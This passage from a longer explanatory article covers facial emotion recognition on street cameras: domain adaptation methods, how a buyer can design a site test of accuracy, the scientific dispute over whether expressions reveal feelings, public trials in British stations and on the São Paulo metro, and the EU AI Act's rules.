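The method reached 75.5% accuracy, about the same as existing methods, and took a hundredth of a second per frame. It combines the faces before choosing a label, so weak signs of a smile in many faces can add up. "Classify and count" would discard those signs by labelling each face neutral. Errors shared across faces also add up, so a high camera that makes everyone's brows look lower could still make the whole group seem negative.

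The press release suggests using the method at concerts, football matches and protests, but reports no test on street footage. The method also gives one label for the whole group, so an operator can't learn from it that 2% of the people are angry. In the earlier example, where 90% of the faces are neutral, the correct label would presumably be "neutral" whether 2% or 4% were angry.

Posture and gestures are easier to see from a distance than faces. At 15 m, a face is only 10 pixels wide in the 1,920-pixel camera's image, but a person 1.7 m tall is about 109 pixels high, so raised fists or slumped shoulders could still be visible. These cues are also ambiguous, since people raise their arms to wave or to hail a taxi. A body recogniser trained on photographs or films would also have a domain gap on the street.

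The surroundings are riskier to use. If the training pictures of angry people often show protests, a network may label marchers angry whenever it detects banners, even if they are cheerful. On a fixed camera, the background also stays much the same, so it can't help distinguish one passer-by from another. It may only raise or lower an emotion's score in every frame.

### Using unlabelled faces from the camera

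Zhang and colleagues avoided methods that need pictures from where the recogniser will be used, because developers may not have any. The operator of a street camera has them, since the camera records new faces all day. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses these pictures without labels. The labelled training pictures are called the source, and the unlabelled ones are called the target.

Many methods rely on adversarial training, which sets two parts of the software against each other. Chen, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, describe three components. A feature extractor F turns each face into a list of numbers, its features. A classifier G chooses an emotion from the features. A discriminator D estimates from the same features how likely the face is to come from the source. Training repeats these steps:

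1. Run a batch of source faces and a batch of target faces through F.
2. Adjust F and G so that G labels the source faces more accurately.
3. Adjust D so that it distinguishes source from target more accurately.
4. Adjust F so that D does this less accurately.

The discriminator's error is:

L = −(average of log D(F(x)) over source faces) − (average of log(1 − D(F(x))) over target faces)

Step 3 lowers L and step 4 raises it. If the features don't indicate whether a face is a source or target face, D can do no better than return 0.5 for every face, which makes L 2 × 0.693, or about 1.39. The hope is that G, which learned from source faces only, will then work on target faces too, because their features look the same.

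Published results were hard to compare because researchers used different networks and datasets. Chen and colleagues therefore tested eleven existing adaptation methods with the same network, ResNet-50. They used RAF-DB as the source and five other datasets in turn as the target. Without adaptation, accuracy averaged 58.8%. Three of the methods did worse, and the best reached 62.1%.

A much simpler procedure labels the target faces with the unadapted network, then continues training the network on these guesses, known as pseudo-labels. It reached 61.3%, matching or beating ten of the eleven.

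Chen and colleagues' own method, AGRA, averaged 66.1%. It adds features from five small regions around the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, which vary less between datasets than the whole face does. In street footage those regions would be only a few pixels wide, and the software would first have to locate them.

*Adaptive Global-Local Representation Learning and Selection for Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces AGLRLS, which combines adversarial training with pseudo-labels. The method uses a pseudo-label only if its score exceeds a threshold.

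A more recent method is GAT-ADA, by Ghaedi, BabaAhmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*. It combines steps 3 and 4 using a gradient reversal layer between F and D. The layer passes the features to D unchanged but reverses the sign of the correction that comes back, so a correction that would have made source and target easier to tell apart makes them harder to tell apart. Two further terms penalise differences between source and target in the features' averages and in how the features vary together.

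The table compares accuracy in per cent, with RAF-DB as the source and ResNet-50 as the network. The average leaves out FER-2013.

| Method | CK+ | JAFFE | SFEW | ExpW | Average of these four | FER-2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 | 59.9 | 54.5 |
| Pseudo-labels only | 77.5 | 54.0 | 48.6 | 69.8 | 62.5 | 56.5 |
| AGRA (2020) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 59.0 |
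| AGLRLS (2024) | 87.6 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 60.7 |
| GAT-ADA (2025) | 88.0 | 54.1 | 58.1 | 73.7 | 68.5 | 98.0 |

GAT-ADA's 98.0% on FER-2013 is not credible. Networks trained on that dataset's own labels scored 71% to 73%, and GAT-ADA never uses those labels. The figure probably comes from an error in the test. Ghaedi and colleagues' headline average of 74.4% depends on the 98.0% result. On the other four datasets, GAT-ADA does slightly worse than AGLRLS.

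GAT-ADA also mixes each face's features with those of two other faces in the same batch. The label for the woman at the crossing could therefore depend partly on which other faces the software processes at the same time.

The largest gain, about 16 points, is on CK+, where the target faces are posed and frontal. AGLRLS gained 6 to 8 points on the web and film datasets. DCD-DAN, another 2025 method in Ghaedi and colleagues' comparison, gained 14 points on SFEW to reach 64.8%. None of the five targets is street footage. A larger domain gap leaves more room for improvement, but it also makes the pseudo-labels less reliable.

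### When alignment matches the wrong emotions

Matching source and target features assumes that both datasets contain the same mix of emotions. Li and Deng give the example of a source that includes frightened faces and a target that has none. If the software forces the features to match, it aligns some target faces with the frightened source faces, and the classifier labels those target faces "fear".

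On a street, the effect could be very large. Suppose alignment makes the distribution of street features match the source exactly, and the classifier makes no errors on the source. It would then give each label to the same share of faces on the street as in the source. With RAF-DB as the source, it would label 20.6% of the street faces neutral and 38.9% happy, whatever their actual expressions. If 90% were actually neutral, at least 69% of all the faces would get the wrong label. Real alignment is only partial, which limits the error, but stronger alignment would push the emotion counts closer to those of the training dataset.

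Li and Deng's method, ECAN, first gives each source face a weight so that the source has the same mix of emotions as the target:

weight of a label = its share in the target / its share in the source

The true label shares in the target data are unknown, so ECAN estimates them from the network's pseudo-labels. The table applies the formula to the earlier three-label example.

| Label | Share in RAF-DB | True street share | Correct weight | Reported street share | Weight from reported share |
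|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20.6% | 90% | 4.4 | 74.8% | 3.6 |
| Happy | 38.9% | 8% | 0.2 | 13.0% | 0.3 |
| Angry | 5.7% | 2% | 0.35 | 12.2% | 2.1 |

The weights for neutral and happy faces are roughly right, but angry source faces would count twice as much as before when they should count about a third as much.

ECAN also aligns each emotion separately, matching the average features of angry source faces to those of target faces with the pseudo-label "anger". Li and Deng argue that the correct pseudo-labels in each group will outweigh the wrong ones. In the street example, only about 8% of the faces labelled angry are actually angry, so this step would mostly match neutral pedestrians to angry training faces.

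ECAN did improve accuracy on the datasets that Li and Deng tested, with an enlarged version of RAF-DB as the source. On AffectNet, plain alignment lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 48.8%, which they attribute to the different label distribution, while ECAN raised it to 51.8%. On FER-2013, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.5% with plain alignment and to 58.2% with ECAN.

Chen and colleagues' version of ECAN beat the unadapted network by about 5 percentage points on average on four of the targets, but on ExpW it scored 47.4%, compared with 67.5% without adaptation. The cause of the drop is uncertain. An operator without labelled faces could not measure accuracy to detect such a loss.

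Gao and colleagues' thresholds address a related problem. Common emotions produce most of the pseudo-labels, so the network learns little about rare ones. AGLRLS therefore lowers the threshold for rare labels:

threshold = θ · (λ + 1)² / 4

Here θ is a fixed value, and λ is the number of pseudo-labels an emotion has received so far, divided by the number for the most common emotion. The threshold is θ for the most common emotion and a quarter of θ for an emotion with no pseudo-labels yet. If θ were 0.8, the software would accept "neutral" only above 0.8 but "anger" above roughly 0.2. The lower threshold is useful on a dataset with a fair number of angry faces, but on a calm street it would admit many doubtful cases of anger into the training data.

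### Labelling street faces

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on web pictures and continues its training on labelled faces from the street camera. This can adapt the network to the camera, the angle, the light and the lack of posing together, because the labelled faces show how people on that street appear in that camera's footage when they are angry, happy or neutral.

Results on film stills give a rough idea of how much such labels help. In the tests of the diffusion classifier, POSTER++ scored 48.9% on SFEW after training on RAF-DB's 12,271 pictures and 57.6% after training on 958 labelled stills from SFEW itself. The diffusion classifier scored 52.1% and 56.2%. Both models did better with the 958 stills than with over twelve times as many web pictures. The gain on street footage might be larger, because street faces differ more from web pictures than film stills do, or smaller, because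 many street faces are too blurred to label.

Labelling a large dataset takes a lot of work. To build AFE, a collection of mostly Asian faces, Chen and colleagues downloaded about 500,000 pictures from a film website and had three or four people label each one, which required 1.5 to 2 million judgments. They kept only the 54,901 pictures on which everyone agreed, or one for about every 30 judgments. At five seconds per judgment, the labelling would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours.

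The full-agreement rule discarded 89% of the pictures. Applied to street footage, it would remove many of the faint and mixed expressions that the recogniser has to learn to handle.

Adapting a recogniser to a single camera requires far fewer labels, but rare expressions still make the work slow. If 2% of passers-by look angry, annotators have to go through about 5,000 people to find 100 angry faces. With five annotators per face and five seconds per judgment, that takes about 35 hours of combined work. Labelling only the faces that the recogniser already calls angry would be quicker, but the new training set would leave out the angry faces that the recogniser misses.

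Semi-supervised methods reduce the labelling work by learning from a few labelled faces and many unlabelled ones. *SIT-FER* (2025) tested its method by hiding the labels of randomly chosen pictures in RAF-DB, AffectNet and SFEW. An operator who labelled a random sample of one camera's faces would be in a similar position, except that anger is probably much rarer on the street. A random sample of 500 passers-by would contain about ten angry faces, very few from which to learn how anger looks on that camera.

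## Testing a recogniser on the footage it will be used on

Labelled street faces can be used to test a recogniser as well as to retrain it, as long as no face is used for both. A buyer can run this test on any product, even if the vendor won't disclose the training pictures, because it requires only the labelled footage and the software's output.

### The claim to be tested

The buyer should write down what the software is supposed to do before anyone runs it. Marketing terms are usually too vague. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports that vendors market the AI cameras now spreading through British towns as able to detect "aggressive behaviour", among other things. Nobody can measure how often a camera detects this correctly until someone decides whether shouting, running or scowling counts.

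The claim also depends on how the recogniser will be used. For an hourly mood figure, the claim could be that the reported share of angry faces stays within two percentage points of what human observers count. For alerts to a guard, it could be that the software finds at least half of the angry faces and that at least half of its alerts are right. The invented recogniser that labelled 12.2% of faces angry on a street where 2% were would fail both tests. It finds half of the angry faces, but far fewer than half of its alerts are right.

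Overall accuracy is a poor measure on a street where 90% of the faces are neutral, because a recogniser could be 90% accurate by labelling every face neutral.

The vendor should then lock the software version and all its settings. If the vendor has adapted the product to the camera, the test footage should come from different days than the footage used to adapt it. Otherwise the test has the same weakness as a held-out test, because both sets of footage show the same weather, the same parked van and perhaps the same people.

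### Choosing the faces

The sample should cover the hours, weather and distances the software will encounter in use. A sample taken from one week in June, for example, would miss the low winter sun. The tester can divide the year into blocks, such as winter mornings and wet evenings, and pick minutes of footage at random from each.

Picking random frames would over-represent people who linger. Testers can avoid this by drawing an imaginary line across the pavement and including everyone who crosses it during a chosen minute. Each person then counts once, at the moment of crossing, however long they stay in view. Lines 5 m and 15 m from the camera would cover both large and small faces.

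Annotators have to find these faces themselves in the raw footage, because a sample that starts from the detector's boxes will leave out every face the detector missed. They should also record people whose faces are completely hidden, since those people are part of the crowd even though no software could label them.

The tester then matches the annotators' boxes with the software's. The resulting confusion matrix has a column for faces that returned no result, a row for faces the annotators couldn't read and a row for boxes that contain no face. In this invented example, the columns give the software's output:

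| Annotators' label | Neutral | Happy | Angry | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (900) | 540 | 54 | 81 | 225 |
| Happy (80) | 15 | 42 | 3 | 20 |
| Angry (20) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Can't tell (200) | 110 | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| Not a face (30) | 4 | 25 | 1 | – |

The software correctly labelled 7 of the 20 angry faces, or 35%. A vendor who leaves out the 5 faces it failed to detect could report 7 of 15, or 47%. The software returned "angry" 117 times, and the annotators agreed in 7 of those cases. The 25 "happy" results in the last row could all come from one poster.

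### Labelling the faces

At least three people, and preferably five, should label each face independently, without seeing the software's output, which would influence them most when a face is ambiguous. They also need a "can't tell" option, or they will guess.

If human labellers work from the street camera's own footage, a brow that looks lowered because of the high angle may mislead both them and the software, and they would then agree with it for the wrong reason. A second camera at eye level, filming the same people from closer up, avoids this for at least part of the sample. Short clips are better than single frames because they show whether someone is talking or chewing.

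Agreement between annotators limits what the test can establish. The usual measure, kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On a calm street, annotators will often agree by chance because most faces are neutral. If two annotators each label 90% of faces neutral, 8% happy and 2% angry, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.45. Albanie and Vedaldi measured a kappa of 0.574 on the clearer web faces of FER-2013. None of the studies described so far measured agreement on street faces.

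A single kappa can also hide disagreement about rare labels. Two annotators might each label 20 of 1,000 faces angry, with only 8 faces in common. They would agree on nearly all the neutral faces, but each would agree with only 40% of the other's angry labels. Recall for anger measured against either annotator's labels would therefore mean little.

Majority votes among annotators help, but small error rates still matter when an expression is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 faces are angry, and the majority labels 16 of them correctly but also labels 1% of the other 980 as angry. About 10 of the 26 faces labelled angry are then wrong, so a perfect recogniser would appear to have a recall of only 62%. The tester should therefore keep the individual votes and report results separately for faces on which all annotators agreed. Those faces are easier, so that result will probably overstate how well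 the software performs on the footage as a whole.

### How many faces the test needs

If 2% of faces are angry, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 angry ones. Suppose the software finds 10 of them. The random error is √(r(1 − r)/n), as in the emotion counts, but r is now the recall and n the number of angry faces. With r = 0.5 and n = 20, the 95% interval is very roughly 28% to 72%. The software might miss most angry faces or find most of them. Narrowing the interval takes a great deal of labelling:

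| Random faces | Angry faces, about | 95% interval for a measured recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 28% to 72% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 45% to 55% |

These intervals again assume that faces are independent, but faces filmed in the same minute are not. If the faces come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of faces divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 faces give about as much information as 530 independent ones. It is therefore better to sample many short periods than a few long ones.

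An operator who wants to correct the count also needs a large sample of neutral faces. A test with 900 neutral faces would measure a false-anger rate of 12% to within about 2 points either way. In the earlier example, a one-point error in that rate moved the corrected anger share by more than two points, so the uncertainty would exceed the true share of 2%. Measuring the rate to within half a point takes about 16,000 neutral faces.

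### Sampling more of the rare labels

The tester can reduce the labelling by choosing more of the faces that are likely to be angry and correcting for this afterwards. Each labelled face gets a weight equal to the number of faces it represents. In the earlier example, a month of footage with 100,000 faces would include 12,200 that the software labelled angry. About 1,000 of those would really be angry, and another 1,000 angry faces would be among the rest. The annotators label 1,000 faces from each group:

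| Software's label | Faces | Labelled by annotators | Found angry | Weight | Estimated angry faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12,200 | 1,000 | 82 | 12.2 | 1,000 |
| Anything else | 87,800 | 1,000 | 11 | 87.8 | 966 |

The weighted recall is 1,000 out of 1,966, or 51%, which is close to the true 50%. Without the weights it would be 82 out of 93, or 88%. A buyer who sees a high recall for a rare emotion should ask how the vendor chose the test faces.

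This design measures precision about twice as accurately as a random sample of 2,000 faces would. It does not improve the recall estimate, which depends on the 11 angry faces the software missed, each of which represents 88 others. The interval for recall still runs from about 39% to 72%. To narrow it, the tester needs a better way to find missed anger, such as a second recogniser of a different kind or a quick first look by an annotator. The tester still needs to check a random sample of the faces outside the selected group.

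Paying actors to walk past looking angry would be cheaper, but the test faces would then be posed.

### Results by size, angle and light

A single confusion matrix for the whole street can hide the software's failure at a particular distance. But dividing the sample quickly leaves few faces in each group. Three face sizes, three angles and two kinds of light make 18 groups, so 1,000 faces leave about 56 in each, of which one is angry. For anger, the tester can realistically report results by only one condition at a time. Neutral faces are common enough for finer groups, although with 50 of them a false-anger rate of 12% is still uncertain by 9 percentage points either way.

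On a fixed camera, large faces are also the ones seen from steeply above, so if the software does worse on large faces, the angle may be the cause. Reporting results for one condition at a time can hide this. A separate table for the most common combinations of conditions, such as near faces at midday, makes it easier to detect. Given Khan and Stinson's results, the tester should also compare false-anger rates between groups of people.

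### What counts as a correct label

So far, "angry" has meant that annotators saw anger. An emotion label can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The visible expression.** The brows are lowered and the lips pressed together. People trained to code action units can check this.
- **What observers infer.** Most people who saw this face would call it angry. A panel of annotators can check this, but the answer depends on what they see besides the face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability*, for example, ratings of the same photographs changed when people also read the scenario the actor was portraying.
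- **What the person feels.** Someone would have to ask the woman at the crossing. People who are angry may be less willing to stop and answer, so even a survey a few metres further on would be biased.

Developers have often inferred emotions directly from facial expressions. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that several automatic tools were built on the assumption that the two are linked, while researchers were still debating it.

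### Whether faces show feelings

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading an emotion from a face. People in that emotional state must make the expression often (reliability), and people in other states must make it rarely (specificity). The pattern must hold across studies and populations (generalisability), and independent evidence must show that people are in that state (validity). On the scale they adopted, a rate of 20% to 39% is weak evidence of reliability or specificity, 40% to 69% is moderate and 70% to 90% is strong.

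In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across emotions. Most studies didn't report how often people made the expression without the emotion, so nobody could calculate overall specificity. Field studies gave similar results. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 showed the smile with raised cheeks that many researchers regard as a sign of real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time.

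*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later version of the analysis. The range of 0.13 to 0.30 that Suresh and colleagues quoted combines two different measures. The 0.13 is the average effect size for how often an emotion occurred together with its full textbook expression, and it rose to 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted. The 0.30 is the correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression.

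These figures limit even software that detects expressions perfectly. In a crowd of 1,000 pedestrians, 60 of them angry, 13 angry people would scowl if the rate were 22%. If 4% of the other 940 also scowled, because of the sun or a difficult text message, that would add 38. Software that flagged every scowl and nothing else would then be flagging a crowd in which only about a quarter were angry. The 4% is invented because the specificity data are missing, and the 22% is an average over several emotions.

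*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, uses the same data but describes the association as up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in social and personality psychology. It also argues that their analysis left out relevant studies, including some that followed the same people through several emotions, and that adding these studies would make the effects larger.

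Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a correlation of 0.30 is substantial for social psychology, where many causes act at once, but it means one variable accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The defenders could add that feelings are hard to measure. If the measures of feeling and of expression each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.43 appears as 0.30. That would support the theory more than it would help the operator, whose camera measures expressions less reliably than a laboratory does.

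Supporters of basic emotion theory also attribute many mismatches to people suppressing or modifying their expressions to suit social rules. Even if this is true, a camera can't detect a scowl that a pedestrian has suppressed.

In *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, Cowen and Prasad (2021) describe how they and their colleagues used neural networks to label expressions and situations in six million public videos from 144 countries. Sixteen expressions occurred in similar situations around the world. Awe, for example, was more common in videos with fireworks, and triumph in videos of sporting events. About 70% of the associations between expressions and situations were shared across the 12 regions studied.

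The expression labels came from a network trained on annotators' impressions, so "awe" means a face that looked awed to them. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* points out that the study doesn't address whether the expressions accurately reflect what people felt, and that the raters used for training were all English speakers in India. People also choose which videos to upload, and they are more likely to upload memorable moments than walks to the shops.

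In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues did ask people what they felt. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, averaged the expressions of everyone who watched the same video, and used those averages to predict the average feeling that viewers reported. The predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but they were only modestly accurate for individuals.

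Two features of the experiment make recognition easier than it would be on a street. Participants were told to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, because people in a pilot had suppressed their reactions. Each average also combined the faces of people who had watched the same video. A crowd watching a street musician resembles that situation, but pedestrians passing a lamp post are reacting to different things, so averaging their faces combines unrelated feelings.

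The table lists the claims each position would allow if the software had passed a site test. The entries are inferred from the general arguments, which don't concern street counts.

| Claim | Barrett and colleagues | Defenders of basic emotions | Cowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5% of visible faces were scowling" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Observers would call 5% of these faces angry" | Yes, for those observers and that context | Yes | Yes |
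| "The crowd felt angrier after the match" | Only with other evidence | Plausible as a tendency | Plausible if people were reacting to the same event |
| "This man feels angry" | No | Some evidence, far from proof | Weak evidence |

The positions differ most on the feelings of crowds. None of them justifies sending a guard to someone because of one facial expression.

### When the software should give no answer

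In the invented confusion matrix, the software returned an emotion for 140 of the 200 faces that no annotator could read. The right output for those faces is "no answer". An operator can reduce these errors by rejecting faces below a certain size or beyond a certain angle. The operator should set these limits using one part of the site sample and test them on the other.

Together, such limits may exclude most of the street. Suppose the minimum face width is 40 pixels and the maximum pitch is 30 degrees, FaceReader's default. With the 1,920-pixel camera, a person looking straight ahead is at the pitch limit when their face is only 30 pixels wide. Closer to the camera, the face is larger but the angle is too steep, so no level face meets both limits. With the 3,840-pixel camera, level faces meet both only between about 4.2 and 6.8 m from the camera along the ground, a strip 2.6 m deep. The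 buyer can calculate this before paying for a test, and moving the camera may be better than relaxing the limits.

A limit on the confidence score seems simpler, but the score is often misleading on unfamiliar pictures. With two labels, softmax depends only on the difference d between the two raw numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A difference d of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The last layer computes d as a weighted sum of the face's features. If a hard shadow produces a feature twice as strong as any in the training pictures, it can double d and raise the score, even though the network wasn't trained on such shadows. In Morjan and Cojocar's compressed video, for example, many labels changed but the confidence scores hardly did.

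Label shift also makes the scores for rare emotions too high. If a network was trained on equal numbers of angry and neutral faces, and the street has 45 neutral faces for every angry one, a face has to score 0.98 for anger before it is as likely to be angry as neutral. With a threshold of 0.8, most of the faces above it could still be neutral.

The operator can check the recogniser's scores against the site sample. Among faces with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, about 85% of the labels should be right. If only 40% are, the operator can raise the threshold or replace the scores with the rates measured on site. The operator can then repeat the check when the season or the camera settings change.

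With every emotion count, the operator should report the share of faces that the recogniser classified. If the recogniser classified only a third of the crowd and labelled 5% of those faces angry, the operator can infer little about the rest, especially if angry people are more likely to look down or stand in the shade.

### Two trials in public places

Organisations running public trials of emotion recognition have disclosed far less than this. In 2022 Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, began a trial of AI cameras at major stations, including London Euston, Leeds and Reading. Cameras at the ticket barriers photographed passengers, and the system sent the pictures to Amazon Rekognition. TechSpot reports that the wider trial also connected older CCTV cameras to Amazon's software.

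The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request. According to Lancefield (2024), in *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, Network Rail wrote in these documents that the analysis could be used to "measure satisfaction" and to increase advertising and retail revenue. Satisfaction is a feeling, so testing whether the software could measure it would have meant comparing its results with what the same passengers said about their journeys.

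Accounts differ. A Network Rail spokesperson told Lancefield's news agency that the system did not analyse emotions, and that it had recorded details such as gender and age range until that part of the programme ended. According to Security Today, the head of Purple Transform, a company working on the trial, told WIRED that the emotion function was discontinued during the tests and that no images were stored while it was active. The second account implies that the function ran for some time. If no images were stored, nobody can now label the footage to measure how accurate the software was.

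The published results concern uses other than emotion recognition. Cisco's *Towards a more rewarding travel experience*, a supplier's account of the camera programme, credits the cameras at Reading's bicycle racks with 13 arrests and a 72% fall in thefts. It says the system can assess a crowd every two minutes but gives no error rate for this analysis, and it doesn't mention emotions. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) says the group complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

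A court ended an experiment with emotion recognition on the São Paulo metro. ViaQuatro, which operates Line 4, introduced doors with built-in advertising screens and cameras in April 2018. According to Biometric Update, the system, made by AdMobilize, tried to recognise the emotion, gender and age of people looking at the advertisements. A court document published by Idec, a Brazilian consumer protection institute, lists seven stations where the doors were installed.

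Idec sued in August 2018. The digital rights group Access Now, which estimated that around 350,000 people were affected, filed an expert opinion arguing that the emotion detection rested on flawed science. But the court decided the case on consent, ruling that any use of software to recognise or detect faces required the passengers' consent and that the company had to stop, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). ViaQuatro appealed and lost in May 2023, when the fine rose fivefold to 500,000 reais, according to Idec (2023).

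No test of the doors' accuracy on São Paulo's passengers seems to be public. The ruling doesn't show how accurate they were, because even a perfectly accurate system would have needed consent. Any site test that films and labels passers-by raises the same legal question, so a buyer has to establish a legal basis for the recordings before making them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A street camera that also watches market traders at their stalls could therefore breach the ban. In other settings, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk. Its recitals exclude software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless someone uses the result to infer an emotion. Reporting that "5% were angry" rather than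 "5% were scowling" can therefore have legal consequences.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, as far as that purpose requires. Under this rule, it would be hard to defend using only studio portraits for a product sold for street cameras. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a buyer can ask which pictures were used to measure it. Article 50 requires operators to inform people exposed to emotion recognition, except in some lawful uses against crime.

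The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules and the duty to inform. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so a buyer should check the amended timetable before relying on them in a contract. A buyer can also write the same demands into the contract and make payment depend on the result of the site test.
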